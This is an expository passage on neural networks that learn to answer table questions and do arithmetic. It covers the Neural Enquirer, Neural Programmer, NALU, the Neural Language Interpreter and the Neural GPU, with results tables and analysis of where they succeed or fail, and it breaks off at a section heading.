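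The nested version, "with fewer participants than the game in Arden", needs all five executors. Executor 1 could read the host city column and mark Arden's row. Executor 2 could read participants and write the value only in the marked row, with zeros elsewhere, so that max pooling copies Arden's 2,100 into the table annotation. Executor 3 can then compare each row's participants with that figure, and the remaining steps are the same as before. The architecture can therefore represent the procedure, but training has to discover it from the error in the final answer.

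### Questions, data and scores

Yin and colleagues generated tables of ten rows and ten columns about imaginary Olympic Games, with columns such as year, host city, medals, duration and the host country's GDP. They used templates to generate four types of questions.

| Type | Example | Executors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up | How many people participated in the game in Beijing? | 2 |
| Superlative | When was the latest game hosted? | 2 |
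| Filtered superlative | How many medals were in the first game after 2008? | 3 |
| Nested | Which country hosted the longest game before the game in Athens? | 5 |

The templates vary the wording, so the network also has to learn that "How big is the country" and "What is the size of the country" refer to the same column. Training used 25,000 or 100,000 examples. In the version Yin and colleagues presented at a June 2016 workshop, nested questions made up two fifths of each training set. The test set had 20,000 questions, 5,000 of each type, and shared no table or query with the training set.

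For comparison, they trained Sempre, a *semantic parser* (a program that translates a question into a formal query and runs it). Sempre took more than three days to train on the smaller set, so they did not try it on the larger one. In the table below, "columns supervised" means that training also indicated which column each executor should read.

| Type | Sempre, 25,000 | Answers only, 25,000 | Answers only, 100,000 | Columns supervised, 25,000 | Columns supervised, 100,000 |
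|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 93.8% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Superlative | 97.8% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Filtered superlative | 34.8% | 80.4% | 98.5% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Nested | 34.4% | 60.5% | 64.7% | 92.1% | 99.7% |
| Overall | 65.2% | 84.0% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

The workshop paper gives the same accuracies as the earlier preprint. Mou and colleagues quote the 25,000-example scores from the 2016 IJCAI conference version, and these also match. In that version's abstract, Yin and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept on small tables.

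Trained on 100,000 examples with answers alone, the network made very few mistakes on the first three types of question. Its accuracy averaged 90.6 per cent over all four types, and nested questions accounted for 94 per cent of the errors.

More training data solved filtered superlatives but not nested questions. Yin and colleagues also trained separate networks on single question types. On filtered superlatives, accuracy rose from 50.4 per cent with 5,000 examples to 95.0 per cent with 20,000 and 100 per cent with 50,000. On nested questions, the same increases in data raised accuracy from 38.8 to 62.7 per cent, and then only to 65.0 per cent.

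### Right answers from the wrong procedure

Even 64.7 per cent overstates how well the network executes queries. If it ignores the sub-query in "Which country hosted the longest game before the game in Athens?" and names the host of the longest game in the whole table, it is still correct whenever that game came before Athens. A comparison with a randomly chosen row keeps between one and nine of the ten rows, five on average, so the longest game overall is among them about half the time.

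Mou and colleagues saw this in their experiments on the same kind of data. One of their systems, described below, answered 52.5 per cent of nested queries correctly but never executed a full query correctly. Their explanation is that a wrong filter still has an even chance of leaving the final result among the candidates.

The Neural Enquirer's score of 64.7% on nested queries is compatible with a network that runs the sub-query less than a third of the time. If it executed a share s of these queries properly and got half of the others right by luck, then s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.647, and s is about 0.29. This estimate is rough, because the network may do something in between, such as filtering on a blurred value.

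The comparison with Sempre needs the same correction. Sempre scored 34.8 and 34.4 per cent on the two harder question types, worse than a system that handled everything except the filter. The Neural Enquirer's 80.4 per cent on filtered superlatives is clearly above that system's level, but its lead on nested questions shows mainly that Sempre was a weak baseline there. The Neural Enquirer also trained faster than Sempre, by about 10 times on an ordinary processor and 100 times on a graphics card.

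### What the attention maps show

Plotting the reader's weights shows which column each executor reads for a given question. For the question about medals and 3,000 participants, executor 3 read participants, executor 4 read medals, and executor 5 gave a high probability to the duration in the correct row. The weights for executors 1 and 2 had no apparent meaning. Although training supplied only answers, the model learned to do the useful work in the last three layers, in the order a person would.

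The network also correctly answered the question about the longest game before Athens, and its last three executors behaved in the same way. The first two should have found Athens and then its year, but their weights were scattered over several columns. Yin and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens as it passes back from the output, as it does in recurrent networks on long inputs.

They also plotted a nested question that the network got wrong, which asked for the audience size at the earliest game that lasted longer than the 1956 game. The maps for the first two executors were scattered, as they were for the correct Athens answer, and the last executor picked the wrong cell. Since the network also had an even chance of getting Athens right by luck, that answer is poor evidence that it executed the sub-query.

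The maps also leave some doubt about which operations the network performs. A reader with scattered weights still passes on a mixture of several columns, and the annotator might extract the right one from it. A sharp weight on medals doesn't establish that executor 4 takes a maximum, either. Yin and colleagues inferred the operations from the columns and the correct answers, which is reasonable for the three-step query, where accuracy is 98.5 per cent. As with the Differentiable Neural Computer's plans, a stricter check would be to intervene, for instance by swapping the marks on two rows, and see whether the answer changes to match.

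### Telling each executor which column to read

To help the early executors, Yin and colleagues added step supervision. For each training question they knew which column each step should use, because they had generated the question from a formal query. They rewarded the network for putting weight on that column:

objective = log p(correct answer) + α Σ log ω(correct column for executor ℓ)

The sum runs over the executors, and α, the strength of the extra signal, was 0.2. The signal only indicated which column to look at, so the network still had to learn from the answers what to do with that column, such as whether to keep the larger or smaller values.

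With this signal, accuracy on nested questions rose from 64.7 to 99.7 per cent on the larger set. On the smaller set, which had about 10,000 nested questions, it reached 92.1 per cent. A network trained on 50,000 nested questions and no other kind, without supervision of columns, had reached 65.0 per cent. In the Athens question, every executor now put a weight of 1.0 on the right column. Only the first two executors' weights had changed.

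The architecture and the kind of data were the same in both cases, so the five executors can represent a nested query, but they did not learn to do so from answers alone. The practical difficulty is getting the labels. A program that writes questions can also generate the labels, but for questions that people ask, somebody has to work out the steps.

### Unseen names and unseen combinations of columns

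All of these scores are for new tables and new questions of the types used in training. Yin and colleagues also ran two tests of transfer.

In the first, they replaced every city and country in the test questions with a name absent from training. They had prepared for this by training the embeddings only of words that matter to the operations, such as "longest", "before" and the numbers. Place names kept their random initial vectors throughout. A fixed random vector carries no information about Beijing, so the network can only use it to match the name in the question with the same name in the table, which works equally well for new names.

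With 100,000 examples, overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.6 per cent for familiar names to 89.8 per cent for unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on look-ups with unfamiliar names was 97.6 per cent. For "How many people watched the game in Macau?", executor 3 read the host city column and executor 4 read the host country column, possibly to determine whether Macau was a city or a country. These results are good evidence that the network learned to match names in general. However, the test put new names into familiar query patterns, and it used only familiar numbers, which the network has to order as well as match.

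The second test comes closer to testing composition. The researchers trained the network on tables that each contained one of five groups of five columns, then tested it on tables with all ten columns, using questions that combined columns from different groups. They used 75,000 training examples and 30,000 test examples, with equal numbers of look-ups, superlatives and filtered superlatives.

| Type | Unseen column combinations |
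|---|---|
| Look-up | 68.2% |
| Superlative | 84.8% |
| Filtered superlative | 80.2% |
| Overall | 77.7% |

This is well above chance, since a randomly chosen cell would be right about one time in a hundred, and it shows that the network did not simply memorise which columns go together. But the same types score 98.5 per cent or more on familiar combinations, and a program that could filter on any column and look up any other would score as well on new ones.

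Look-ups had the lowest accuracy, which is odd because they need only two steps. Luck may explain part of this. A look-up depends entirely on finding the right row, and a network that picks a row at random is right one time in ten. On a filtered superlative, a network that fails to filter still has an even chance of answering correctly. If filtering were the only source of error, 68.2 per cent on look-ups would mean finding the right row in 65 per cent of cases, and 80.2 per cent on filtered superlatives would mean filtering correctly in only 60 per cent. By this estimate, the longer questions are slightly harder, and the difficulty is in applying a condition to an unfamiliar set of columns.

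The wider tables may also have lowered accuracy. The test both changed the combinations and doubled the number of columns, so the reader's softmax had to divide its weight among twice as many options. The Differentiable Neural Computer lost accuracy in a similar way when its memory grew. A test on ten-column tables with familiar combinations would have separated the two effects.

Whatever explains the scores, this test has two limits. It changed which columns appear together but kept the same sequences of operations as in training. It also left out nested questions, which the network was already failing on.

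### Five executors and no more

The number of executors limits how deeply the Neural Enquirer can compose operations. A nested question uses all five, so a question with a sub-query inside its sub-query would fit only if some executor performed two operations. Adding a sixth executor to a trained network wouldn't solve this, because each executor has its own weights and the new one would start with random ones. The network also has to learn an operation such as taking a maximum separately in each executor that might need it, whereas a program can call the same instruction at any point.

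No test question was deeper than the training questions, and all tables in the main experiments had ten rows. The experiments therefore don't show whether the network generalises to deeper questions or longer tables. It could plausibly transfer to longer tables, because the design is symmetric and its formulas don't include the number of rows.

The design extends to questions that join information from several tables. Yin and colleagues gave each table its own executor in every layer. When an executor annotates a row, it also uses attention to fetch relevant row annotations from the other tables.

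### Coupling learned and exact executors

Mou and colleagues observed that the Neural Enquirer's column weights usually correspond to the columns a formal query would use. They used those weights to train a second system whose operations are exact.

Their *symbolic executor* has six operations written by hand:

- select the row whose value appears in the question
- take the row with the smallest value
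- take the row with the largest value
- keep rows with a value greater than the selected row's
- keep rows with a value less than the selected row's
- return a value

At each step, a small recurrent network picks one operation and one column. The operation then runs as ordinary code and marks each row as selected or not. A nested question takes four steps with these operations, because comparing rows with a selected row takes only one step.

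The picks are discrete, so no gradient passes through them. Mou and colleagues instead trained the system by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries sequences at random and the choices that led to a right answer are made more likely. With six operations, ten columns and four steps, a random sequence has a 1 in 6⁴ × 10⁴ chance (about 1 in 13 million) of being the correct one, but about a 1 in 100 chance of giving the correct answer by accident. Nearly all the early rewards therefore go to wrong sequences, which makes it difficult for learning to get started.

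To fix this, they first trained a neural executor on answers alone and used the column it weighted most heavily at each step as a label. These labels were right at most 70 per cent of the time. They trained the symbolic executor on the labels for 40 passes through the data, then switched to reinforcement learning. All the results below come from the 25,000-example set. An execution counts as correct only if every operation and column is right.

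| Type | Reinforcement alone: answer | Reinforcement alone: execution | Coupled: answer | Coupled: execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Superlative | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Filtered superlative | 51.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Nested | 52.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Overall | 75.8% | 49.5% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

Without the labels, the system learned only the last one or two steps of the harder queries. Of three runs from different random starts, one still had almost no correct executions after 2,000 passes through the data. The other two began to improve only after 200 passes and then stopped improving. The table shows the run that did best on validation data, so both methods look better there than they would on average.

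Every choice in the symbolic executor's sequence receives the same reward, so the training signal can't fade through a stack of layers. Yet the executor stalled at the same point as the Neural Enquirer, having learned the late steps but not the early ones. Fading gradients are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the Neural Enquirer's failure. It may matter just as much that a network that has learned only the last steps already gets half the answers right, and that small changes to the early steps seldom improve on that.

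The coupled system shows the opposite discrepancy on filtered superlatives, where it got 99.9 per cent of answers right but only 91.0 per cent of executions. About half of the wrong sequences would give the right answer by chance, but nearly all of them did. Presumably most reached the same result by a different route.

Mou and colleagues then transferred knowledge in the other direction, using the trained symbolic executor's column choices to supervise each step of the neural executor. The neural executor's overall accuracy rose from 84.0 to 96.5 per cent, compared with the 96.4 per cent that Yin and colleagues had reached using the true columns. The system can therefore produce the labels that seemed to require a human annotator, provided that someone has written the exact operations. The coupled system also ran two to five times faster than the neural one and spent most of its time choosing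 the operations.

In a pilot experiment, Mou and colleagues tried to make the neural executor's row annotations more like symbols by replacing each vector with a single gate for "selected" or "not selected". The gates were hard to interpret and accuracy fell. The network had apparently been using the annotations for more than marking rows.

This is strong evidence that a network can learn from answers which operations a question calls for, but to get this result, Mou and colleagues gave up end-to-end training and supplied the operations themselves. They also assumed during training that the number of steps in each question was known. Their test questions had the same types and depths as the training questions, so they did not test deeper nesting.

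### Beyond generated questions

Questions generated from templates are far more regular than questions written by people. In the slides *Neural Responder, Answerer, Enquirer, Copier, etc*, Mou remarked that language produced from templates is close to a formal language, which makes the Neural Enquirer "a kind of Pseudo Compiling". Mou also complained that networks of this type had become so complicated that it was hard to tell which part was responsible for their performance.

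Later systems moved to questions written by people and learned from far more text and tables. *TAPAS* (2020), which selects cells and an operation such as counting, reached 42.6 per cent accuracy on the WikiTableQuestions benchmark after training on answers. TAPEX, described in *A Survey on Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2022), returned to the Neural Enquirer's aim on a larger scale. It learned to imitate a program that executes SQL, the standard language for database queries, by predicting the result of each query on a table.

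Language models that answered table questions directly still struggled with composition. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), they got about 70 per cent of simple look-ups right but did much worse on questions that combined several operations. Systems that wrote SQL for a database to execute stayed accurate on such questions when the tables were cleanly structured, but failed when the tables were less regular.

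When a database executes the query, the network still has to compose it. *GLARE* (2026) tested a language model with 9 billion weights that had been trained to write SQL from a fixed set of templates. The model was 100 per cent accurate on chains of filters that were absent from training. It scored zero on constructs that were absent from training, including one form of sub-query. In those cases it wrote the nearest query it had learned, and all of these queries ran without an error message.

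## Does it help to build the operations in?

The Neural Enquirer had to learn from answers how to filter rows and find a maximum. In *Neural Programmer*, Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015) instead wrote the operations by hand as exact formulas, so the network only had to learn which operation and which column to pick at each of four steps. They still trained it only on questions, tables and answers. The system answered generated questions almost perfectly, but it could not answer a question that needed an operation nobody had written.

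### Exact operations on a weighted set of rows

One recurrent network turns the question into a vector q. Another keeps a vector h that records the operations and columns picked so far. At step t, a softmax gives every operation a weight:

α_t = softmax(U tanh(W [q; h_t]))

U contains one learned vector per operation, and W is a learned matrix. A second softmax of the same form gives every column a weight.

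The operations pass information along through a *row selector* s, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every row and starts at 1 everywhere. If T(i, j) is the number in row i and column j, the central definitions are:

- **sum** of column j: Σᵢ s_{t−1}(i) T(i, j)
- **count**: Σᵢ s_{t−1}(i)
- **greater**: 1 for row i if T(i, j) > p, otherwise 0
- **and**: min(s_{t−1}(i), s_{t−2}(i))

"Lesser" makes the opposite comparison to "greater", and "or" combines the same two selectors as "and". "Assign" outputs the selected cells of a column, "reset" selects every row again, and "difference" subtracts one earlier result from another. The threshold p is a number from the question. The system removes the numbers before the network reads the question, and a third softmax picks one for each comparison, using the words just before each number.

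During training, each step applies all the operations to all the columns and takes a weighted sum of the results. At test time, the system uses only the top choice from each softmax. This leaves an ordinary four-line program that a person can read and check.

The network that chooses the program doesn't take the numbers in the table or the question as input, so larger numbers or more rows can't change its choice. The operations are also exact at any size, so the design guarantees this kind of generalisation before any training.

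### A four-step program

One of the paper's test questions was "greater 50.32 C and lesser 20.21 E sum H": add up column H over the rows where C is above 50.32 and E is below 20.21. The trained network picked "greater" on C, "lesser" on E, "and", and finally "sum" on H. On four invented rows, the program runs like this:

| C | E | H | Step 1: greater, C | Step 2: lesser, E | Step 3: and |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
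| 62 | 15 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 71 | 44 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | −8 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 3 | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Step 4 adds 12 and 28 to give 40. Step 2 compares every row in the table, including those that step 1 ruled out, so the program needs "and" to combine the results of the two steps.

Now suppose that, partway through training, the network puts a weight of 0.9 on the right operation at every step and the rest on operations that don't affect this result. The two good rows have a selector value of 0.9 after each comparison and 0.81 after "and". The final answer is 0.9 × 0.81 × 40, or about 29.2. Switching to hard choices changes this to 40, but the switch is safe only if the right choice already has the largest weight at every step.

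### Results on generated questions

Neelakantan and colleagues trained the system on 50,000 generated examples. Training tables had 30 to 100 rows of numbers between −100 and 100, while test tables had 120 rows and numbers between −200 and 200. Every test question came from a different template, such as "greater [number] A and lesser [number] B sum C", and some templates did not appear in training.

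| Questions | Test templates | Templates seen in training | Accuracy | Minimum accuracy on unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column | 23 | 100% | 100% | none unseen |
| Ten columns | 7,900 | 62.44% | 99.13% | 97.7% |
| Five columns, varied wording | 24,000 | 31.31% | 88.99% | 84.0% |
| Five columns, some with text | 14,600 | 31.02% | 98.03% | 97.1% |

The last column is calculated from the others. With ten columns, 37.56 per cent of the test questions came from unseen templates, and the network got 0.87 per cent of all questions wrong. Even if every error fell on an unseen template, the error rate on those questions would be 0.87 / 37.56, or 2.3 per cent, and the accuracy would be 97.7 per cent.

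The paper concludes that the network is "a powerful compositional model", because an unseen template requires a sequence of actions that it never performed in training. How far this supports composition depends on what counts as a new action. The 23 single-column templates are 23 patterns of operations. With C columns to fill the slots in these patterns, the number of templates is

8C³ + 8C² + 6C + 1

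because eight patterns mention three columns, eight mention two, six mention one, and a plain count mentions none. The formula gives 307 templates for three columns and 1,231 for five, which are exactly the paper's figures. For ten it gives 8,861, somewhat more than the 7,900 the paper lists. Since 50,000 training examples would cover 23 patterns many times over, the unseen ten-column templates almost certainly needed no new sequence of operations. They needed a familiar sequence with a new combination of columns. In the other two tests, the novelty also included synonyms such as "larger than" for "greater", or different words to match in the table.

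Some unseen templates were also equivalent to training templates, with the same two conditions in the opposite order. So the result shows only that the network can choose columns independently of one another. This is still useful, since the Neural Enquirer did much worse on unseen combinations of columns. However, the Neural Enquirer's test was harder because it withheld every pairing between certain groups of columns, whereas Neural Programmer's training data lacked some combinations only by chance.

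### One operation that often failed

Neelakantan and colleagues report that almost all the errors were on questions that required "difference". Each test question has its own template, so the percentages can be converted into counts. With five columns, the network was 99.11 per cent accurate, which is 11 errors in 1,231 questions. The grammar has two difference templates per column, so only ten of those questions asked for a difference. If nearly all the errors were on them, the network failed nearly every difference question, but this barely lowered the average because such questions made up less than one per cent of the test. With ten columns, there were 69 errors and at most 20 difference questions, so most of the errors must have come from something else.

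The definition of this operation may explain part of the trouble:

difference_t = answer_{t−3} − answer_{t−1}

For "sum A diff count", the program has to be sum, reset, count, difference, in exactly those positions. A partly right program also gets close enough to the right answer to weaken the training signal. The sum of 65 random numbers between −100 and 100 is typically several hundred above or below zero, but the count is only 65, so a network that outputs just the sum removes most of the error without subtracting anything.

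### The comparison with an LSTM

As a baseline, Neelakantan and colleagues trained three-layer LSTMs, with and without attention, on an easier task. Each table had one column of four to seven numbers between −10 and 10, every answer was a single number, and the LSTMs had unlimited fresh training examples. The best accuracy was close to 80 per cent, and it dropped to 30 per cent when test numbers ranged from −50 to 50. Neural Programmer reached 100 per cent with 50,000 examples.

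The LSTM had to learn addition as well as the meaning of the questions, while Neural Programmer had addition built in. The gap therefore measures how much having to learn arithmetic from examples hurts performance. It doesn't show that Neural Programmer is better at working out which operations a question calls for.

### Noise in the gradient

Even with exact operations, training rarely found the right programs. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) reports 216 training runs of Neural Programmer on the single-column task, with three random starts for each of 72 combinations of training settings. Only one run reached 100 per cent.

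Their remedy was to add a random number to every component of the gradient g at each training step:

g_t ← g_t + N(0, σ_t²), with σ_t² = η / (1 + t)^0.55

N is a normal distribution centred on zero. With η = 1, the typical size of the noise is 1 at the start, 0.15 after a thousand steps and 0.08 after ten thousand. Early in training, the noise can move the network away from a poor program it has begun to converge on, and later it is too small to disturb a good one.

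With noise, nine of the 216 single-column runs were perfect, and accuracy on five-column tables with the best settings rose from 95.3 to 98.7 per cent. The other 96 per cent of single-column runs still fell short, so the headline accuracies describe the best networks from a large search.

Noise seems to make up for poor starting weights. In a 20-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, it raised the best accuracy from 11.4 to 94.5 per cent when all the weights started at zero, but made no real difference when they started at carefully chosen random values. Researchers knew how to choose such values for ordinary networks but had no comparable method for a network that selects operations.

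### Questions that people ask

Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, moved to WikiTableQuestions, a set of about 22,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia. They had to change the list of operations first. The new list had 15, chosen to match closely those of an earlier semantic parser. It had no "sum" or "difference", and it added operations such as "first", "previous", "most frequent entry" and "argmax", which finds the row with the largest value:

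argmax(i, j) = max(0, s(i) − Σₖ [T(i, j) < T(k, j)] s(k))

The square bracket is 1 when the comparison holds and 0 otherwise, so a row keeps its weight only if no selected row beats it. With this operation, the system can express the earlier question about which game had the most medals among those with fewer than 3,000 participants. The program is `reset`, `less than (participants)`, `argmax (medals)`, `print (days)`. After the `less than` step, Belmont and Eastholm have a selector value of 0, so their higher medal counts don't affect Corvale. The `argmax` step then keeps Corvale at 1 and sets Arden and Dunmore to 0, so the answer is 17.

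The 2015 version had no maximum operation, so no amount of training would have let it answer this question. Neither version can express "fewer participants than the game in Arden", because both can compare values only with numbers written in the question. The Neural Enquirer can at least represent that query. Hand-written operations make each step exact, but they limit what the network can represent, so the designer has to foresee every kind of question.

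Real questions also blur the training signal. If the answer is 3 and the table contains a 3, the correct program might count rows or look up a cell. Neelakantan and colleagues computed the error for both readings and let the closer one dominate. The results were modest:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Earlier semantic parser | 37.1% |
| Neural Programmer, one network | 34.2% |
| Neural Programmer, 15 networks averaged | 37.7% |
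| Sequence-to-sequence network without built-in operations | 8.9% |

The sequence-to-sequence figure comes from a subset with shorter inputs, so the built-in operations clearly helped. When the researchers replaced soft selection with hard choices and reinforcement learning, the network learned nothing, probably because so few of the millions of possible programs earn a reward. A single network got 53 per cent of its training questions right, about 20 percentage points more than on new ones, which suggests that the roughly 10,000 training examples were too few.

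Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, read the programs produced by a trained copy and found that it also relied on shortcuts. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it picked the operation "first", which selects the top row of the table. That was correct only because the table listed nations in order of gold medals. The network chooses operations based on the question, the column names and matches between the question and the table, so it cannot check the order of the rows. Accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 per cent on tables altered to expose such shortcuts.

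Small changes in wording did more damage. Adding "in not a lot of words" to the end of a question cut accuracy to 10 per cent, apparently because words such as "not" had become triggers for particular operations. Mudrakarta and colleagues tried each of four such phrases at the start and then at the end of every question, and the network answered only 3.3 per cent of questions correctly every time. When they gave it an empty question, it still produced a program, and on average 37 per cent of the operations it chose for real questions matched that default program.

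A model with exact operations can therefore still reach the right answer by the wrong procedure. But exact operations make the wrong procedure much easier to detect, because a reader can immediately see that the model used "first" instead of "argmax", whereas the Neural Enquirer's annotations are hard to read.

### Learning arithmetic in the weights

A designer can build in only part of an operation. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) built a layer that does exact arithmetic when its weights take certain simple values, and left training to find those values. They were responding to a basic weakness of ordinary networks, which they showed by training small networks to reproduce their input. The networks trained on numbers from −5 to 5, and their error rose steeply outside that range.

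Their first unit, the neural accumulator, computes a = Wx, a weighted sum of its inputs. Each weight has the form

W = tanh(Ŵ) · σ(M̂)

where σ squeezes a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts Ŵ and M̂. The product tends to settle near −1, 0 or 1, which mean subtract, ignore and add. Exact weights matter outside the training range. A weight of 0.98 instead of 1 is off by 0.1 when the input is 5, but by 20 when it is 1,000.

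The full unit, the NALU, adds a second path that multiplies by adding logarithms, and a gate g that chooses between the two:

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))
y = g · a + (1 − g) · m

With weights of 1 on inputs of 3 and 4, the second path adds log 3 and log 4, then exponentiates the sum to get 12. A weight of −1 on an input makes the path divide by that input. In the original experiments, the NALU's error outside the training range was 0.0 for addition, subtraction and multiplication, on a scale where 100 is the error of an untrained network. An LSTM's error was between 96 and 98 on the same operations when the inputs came in sequence.

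These errors came from single trained models, and other researchers could not reproduce them reliably. Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, argued that an arithmetic rule is either right or wrong, so the useful measure is how often training finds it. Their task was to add two overlapping subsets of 100 inputs and then combine the totals. The inputs ranged from 1 to 2 in training and from 2 to 6 in the test. A run succeeded if its test error was below that of a solution with weights off by 0.00001. Over 100 random starts, the NALU succeeded in 14 per cent of runs on addition and in none on multiplication or division. A plain linear layer succeeded on addition in every run.

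The gate was one cause of the problem. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) repeats a simple demonstration. The gate is a function of the inputs, g = σ(Gx), so if it selects addition for 2 and 2, it must favour multiplication for −2 and −2. The multiplying path also discards signs, so the result is 4 instead of the correct sum, −4. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020) reports that the gate chose a path almost at random, and that when it chose the wrong one, the right path received no gradient, so the model could not recover. Neural Programmer's choice among operations was probably easier to train because its operations were correct from the start, while the NALU has to learn its two paths and the choice between them together.

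Madsen and Johansen's solution was to remove the choice. They made separate units for addition and multiplication and let the designer stack them in the right order. The multiplication unit computes

z = Πᵢ (Wᵢ xᵢ + 1 − Wᵢ)

A weight of 1 includes an input in the product, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1. The unit can handle negative numbers because it doesn't use logarithms. Placed after their addition unit, it succeeded in 98 per cent of runs on the multiplication task. It cannot divide, because dividing by numbers near zero produces very large outputs that disrupt training. It also failed to learn from inputs between 1.1 and 1.2, as did all the other multiplication models.

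Even the improved unit could reach the right answer in the wrong way. In one experiment, an image network converted handwritten digits to numbers, which the unit then multiplied. For the digit 9, the image network could output 81 while the unit used a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. Madsen and Johansen had to add a penalty to prevent this.

These units also compose in a much weaker sense than Neural Programmer. After training, the weights encode one fixed expression, such as (x₁ + x₂) × (x₃ − x₄), and the unit must be retrained to compute a different one. One extension, CalcNet, handles new expressions, but its designers supply the composition by hand. According to Mistry and colleagues, it uses a parser with fixed rules to break each expression into sub-expressions, and the input must state which operations to use.

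### Learning the operations themselves

The Neural Language Interpreter (NLI) learns a set of discrete operations and how to combine them. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained it on a different kind of problem, in which the network receives a few input-output pairs that all follow one hidden rule and must apply that rule to a new input.

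An encoder reads the pairs and writes a program, a sequence of tokens from a learned vocabulary. The tokens have no meaning at first. An executor then runs the program one token at a time, using the same network at every step, so a longer program only needs more steps. One special token means "do nothing", which allows programs of different lengths. A penalty on the number of different tokens encourages the network to reuse existing tokens in new programs.

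Soft choices would blur the results from step to step. The NLI therefore uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores before each softmax and gradually lowers the temperature during training. The choices start as blends that gradients can improve and gradually become nearly all-or-nothing, which avoids an abrupt switch like Neural Programmer's. The executor uses the same technique to turn its intermediate results back into nearly discrete symbols after every step.

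In one experiment, the network had to shift a sequence of 20 symbols to the left. It was trained on shifts of one to five places and tested on shifts of six to ten. It learned to use token 231 for a shift of one and token 476 for a shift of two. For a shift of eight, which was not in its training data, it used token 231 four times and token 476 twice.

The NLI found that program at test time by improving the encoder's initial guess with gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and changes only the program until the program reproduces the example pairs. It runs this search from many starting points at once.

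| Test | Encoder's first guess | After gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Longer shifts than in training | 0% | 99% |
| Shorter shifts than in training | 0% | 100% |
| Two operations combined after training on single ones | 17% | 91% |

Every version scored 100 per cent on tasks like those in training, but on new ones the first guess was no better than a standard network's. Training had produced operations that compose and an executor that runs new combinations of them correctly, but the encoder fails to propose those combinations. The search makes up for this because the system can check candidate programs against the example pairs. A table question comes with no such examples, so Neural Programmer would have nothing to check candidate programs against.

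The discrete, step-by-step structure was essential. The full system averaged 97 per cent accuracy on the new tasks, compared with 1 per cent without discrete programs, 2 per cent without step-by-step execution and 5 per cent when the executor's intermediate results were no longer discrete. Macfarlane and colleagues didn't have to specify any operation, but they had to assume that the task breaks down into a sequence of reusable steps with discrete results.

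On DeepCoder, a harder benchmark of short programs that manipulate lists, the NLI was competitive with ExeDec, a system that trains on the correct programs. An older design that encodes the whole program as one vector did better than the NLI at switching the order of familiar concepts, so a learned vocabulary doesn't help with every kind of recombination.

The NLI's operations can't take arguments, and its programs can't branch. It can learn "shift by one" and repeat it, but it can't learn a single "add k" that works for any k. A filter such as "fewer than 3,000 participants" needs such an argument. Neural Programmer could handle this kind of filter because its designers had written the mechanism that passes a number from the question into the comparison.

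## Can a network learn arithmetic for numbers of any length?

The NALU receives each number as a single value, so it can add 7,000 as easily as 7. A network that receives numbers as strings of digits has to learn to line up the digits, add each column and carry. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained such a network, the Neural GPU, using only problems and their answers. After training on numbers of up to 20 bits (binary digits), it multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error. A year later, other researchers found that most networks of this type failed at decimal addition when a carry ran across ten places.

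### One rule across a grid

The Neural GPU places the whole input on a grid before it computes anything. The sum 5 + 14, written in binary with the lowest bit first, becomes the nine symbols 1010+0111. The grid has four columns and one row for each symbol, and every cell holds a vector of 24 numbers. Each symbol's embedding goes into the first column of its row, and all other cells start at zero.

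At each step, a *convolution* updates every cell at once. It computes a cell's new content from the three-by-three block of cells around it, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. The update has gates like those of a GRU:

s ← u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B)

Here s is the grid, ∗ is the convolution, U and B are learned, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Further convolutions compute the gates u and r from the grid, with entries between 0 and 1. A cell keeps its content where u is 1 and takes the new value where u is 0. Each step applies two such layers. The network takes as many steps as the input has symbols, then reads the answer from the first column.

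A longer number needs more rows and steps, but the network uses the same weights, about 30,000 in total. The number of steps therefore has no fixed limit, whereas the Neural Enquirer has five.

### Enough computation for multiplication

Multiplying two numbers by the school method requires one small product for every pair of digits, so 20-digit numbers need 400 products and 2,000-digit numbers need 4 million. A recurrent network does a fixed amount of work for each symbol it reads, so when the numbers double in length, its work doubles while the number of products quadruples. The Neural Turing Machine has the same limit, according to *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016). The Neural GPU updates every row of its grid at every step, so its work quadruples too. For two 2,000-bit numbers, it takes 4,001 steps on a grid of 16,004 cells, or about 64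 million cell updates in each layer.

Each convolution in the Neural GPU uses only nearby cells, so a bit at one end of the grid needs many steps to affect the other end. Kaiser and Sutskever point out that *cellular automata*, grids of cells with a few discrete states that all follow one local rule, have the same restriction. They can still multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n, using Atrubin's algorithm. The Neural GPU is similar except that its cells hold continuous values, so it is reasonable to expect that some setting of its weights can multiply.

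### No errors at 2,000 bits

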